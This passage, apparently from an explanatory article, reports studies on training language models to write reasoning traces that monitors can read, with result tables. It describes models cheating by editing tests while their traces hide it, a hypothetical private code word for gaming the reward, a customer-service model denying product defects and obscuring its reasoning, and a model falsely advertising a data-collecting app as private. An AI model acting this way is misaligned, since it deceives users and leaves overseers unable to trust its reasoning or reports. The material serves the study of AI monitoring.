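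A model could earn this reward with a private code, such as writing "blue" whenever it is going to edit the test. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. If, before training, the model didn't edit the test after writing "blue", it is penalised for learning to do so. They also focus training on the less informative traces, so that a model can't improve its average by adding detail to traces that were already clear.

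One experiment used the small Qwen model from the earlier section, which had learned to pass visible tests by cheating while its traces showed little sign of it. The score in the table is calculated from the average rates, and "no penalty" means training without the limit on changing outputs.

| Model | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms | TPR × TNR |
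|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| No penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| Rewarded only for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.04 |

The full method made the model more honest and easier to monitor. The trace swap described earlier showed that most of the improvement in its programs came from writing different traces. Trace length explains little of the gain in detection. The model that the researchers rewarded only for length wrote traces of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

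Training without the penalty looks even better by OpenAI's score, but it produces false alarms about five times as often as the full method. Based on the averages in the table, about 78% of alarms would be right with the full method, compared with about 25% without the penalty. Part of that difference arises because the model trained without the penalty rarely cheats, which is desirable, but that model also writes far fewer correct programs. As with the rejected options, a developer who relied on the score alone would prefer the monitor with the less reliable alarms.

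In another test, a customer-service model had learned to deny product defects and to obscure its reasoning. The new training reduced its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the share of deception that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The method also partly worked on a large model whose traces had become less complete after training to write less. On science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.

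The training can also help with models that have no such defect. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor predicted from unfinished traces whether a small model would give a safe answer. The training raised the monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, from 64% to 75%, although the traces became shorter. Fewer of the unfinished traces contained a plan to comply that the model later dropped, so the monitor saw fewer rejected plans that could mislead it.

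Anwar and colleagues don't know whether the gains would survive further training or determined attempts at evasion. Scoring every output under every trace takes a lot of computation when an agent takes many steps, so the method isn't yet practical for long runs. On the harmful requests, the traces became better guides to the answer but had no more measurable influence on it. Training can also reward a trace for information that no monitor needs, since, as Fu and colleagues object, information about the output need not concern the property that a developer wants to detect.

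Their own approach trains models to explain how a particular part of the prompt affected them. They tried three training methods on three models and tested each with three monitors, giving 27 combinations. The type of score OpenAI uses improved in all 27, and a stricter version based on the lower limit improved in 26. The largest gain was for a Mistral model, which rose from 46 to 76 out of 100, or from 37 to 62 on the stricter version.

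In one example, a model had to advertise an app that claimed to protect privacy but collected its users' data. According to the prompt, the app would get fewer downloads unless the model promoted privacy. Before training, the model wrote that it refused to put downloads ahead of honesty, but then advertised the app as private. After training, it still advertised the app as private, but its reasoning connected that choice to the pressure for downloads.

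That helps the monitor but not the app's users. One of the three methods rewards the model most when it does what the pressure encourages and explains why, and gives no reward when it does neither. On tasks that encourage deception, this favours openly planned deception over honesty. The scores measure how well a monitor detects the prompt's influence, so they would not show an increase in deception. Fu and colleagues didn't test models instructed to conceal their reasoning, and they accept that higher scores don't prove the traces are more faithful.
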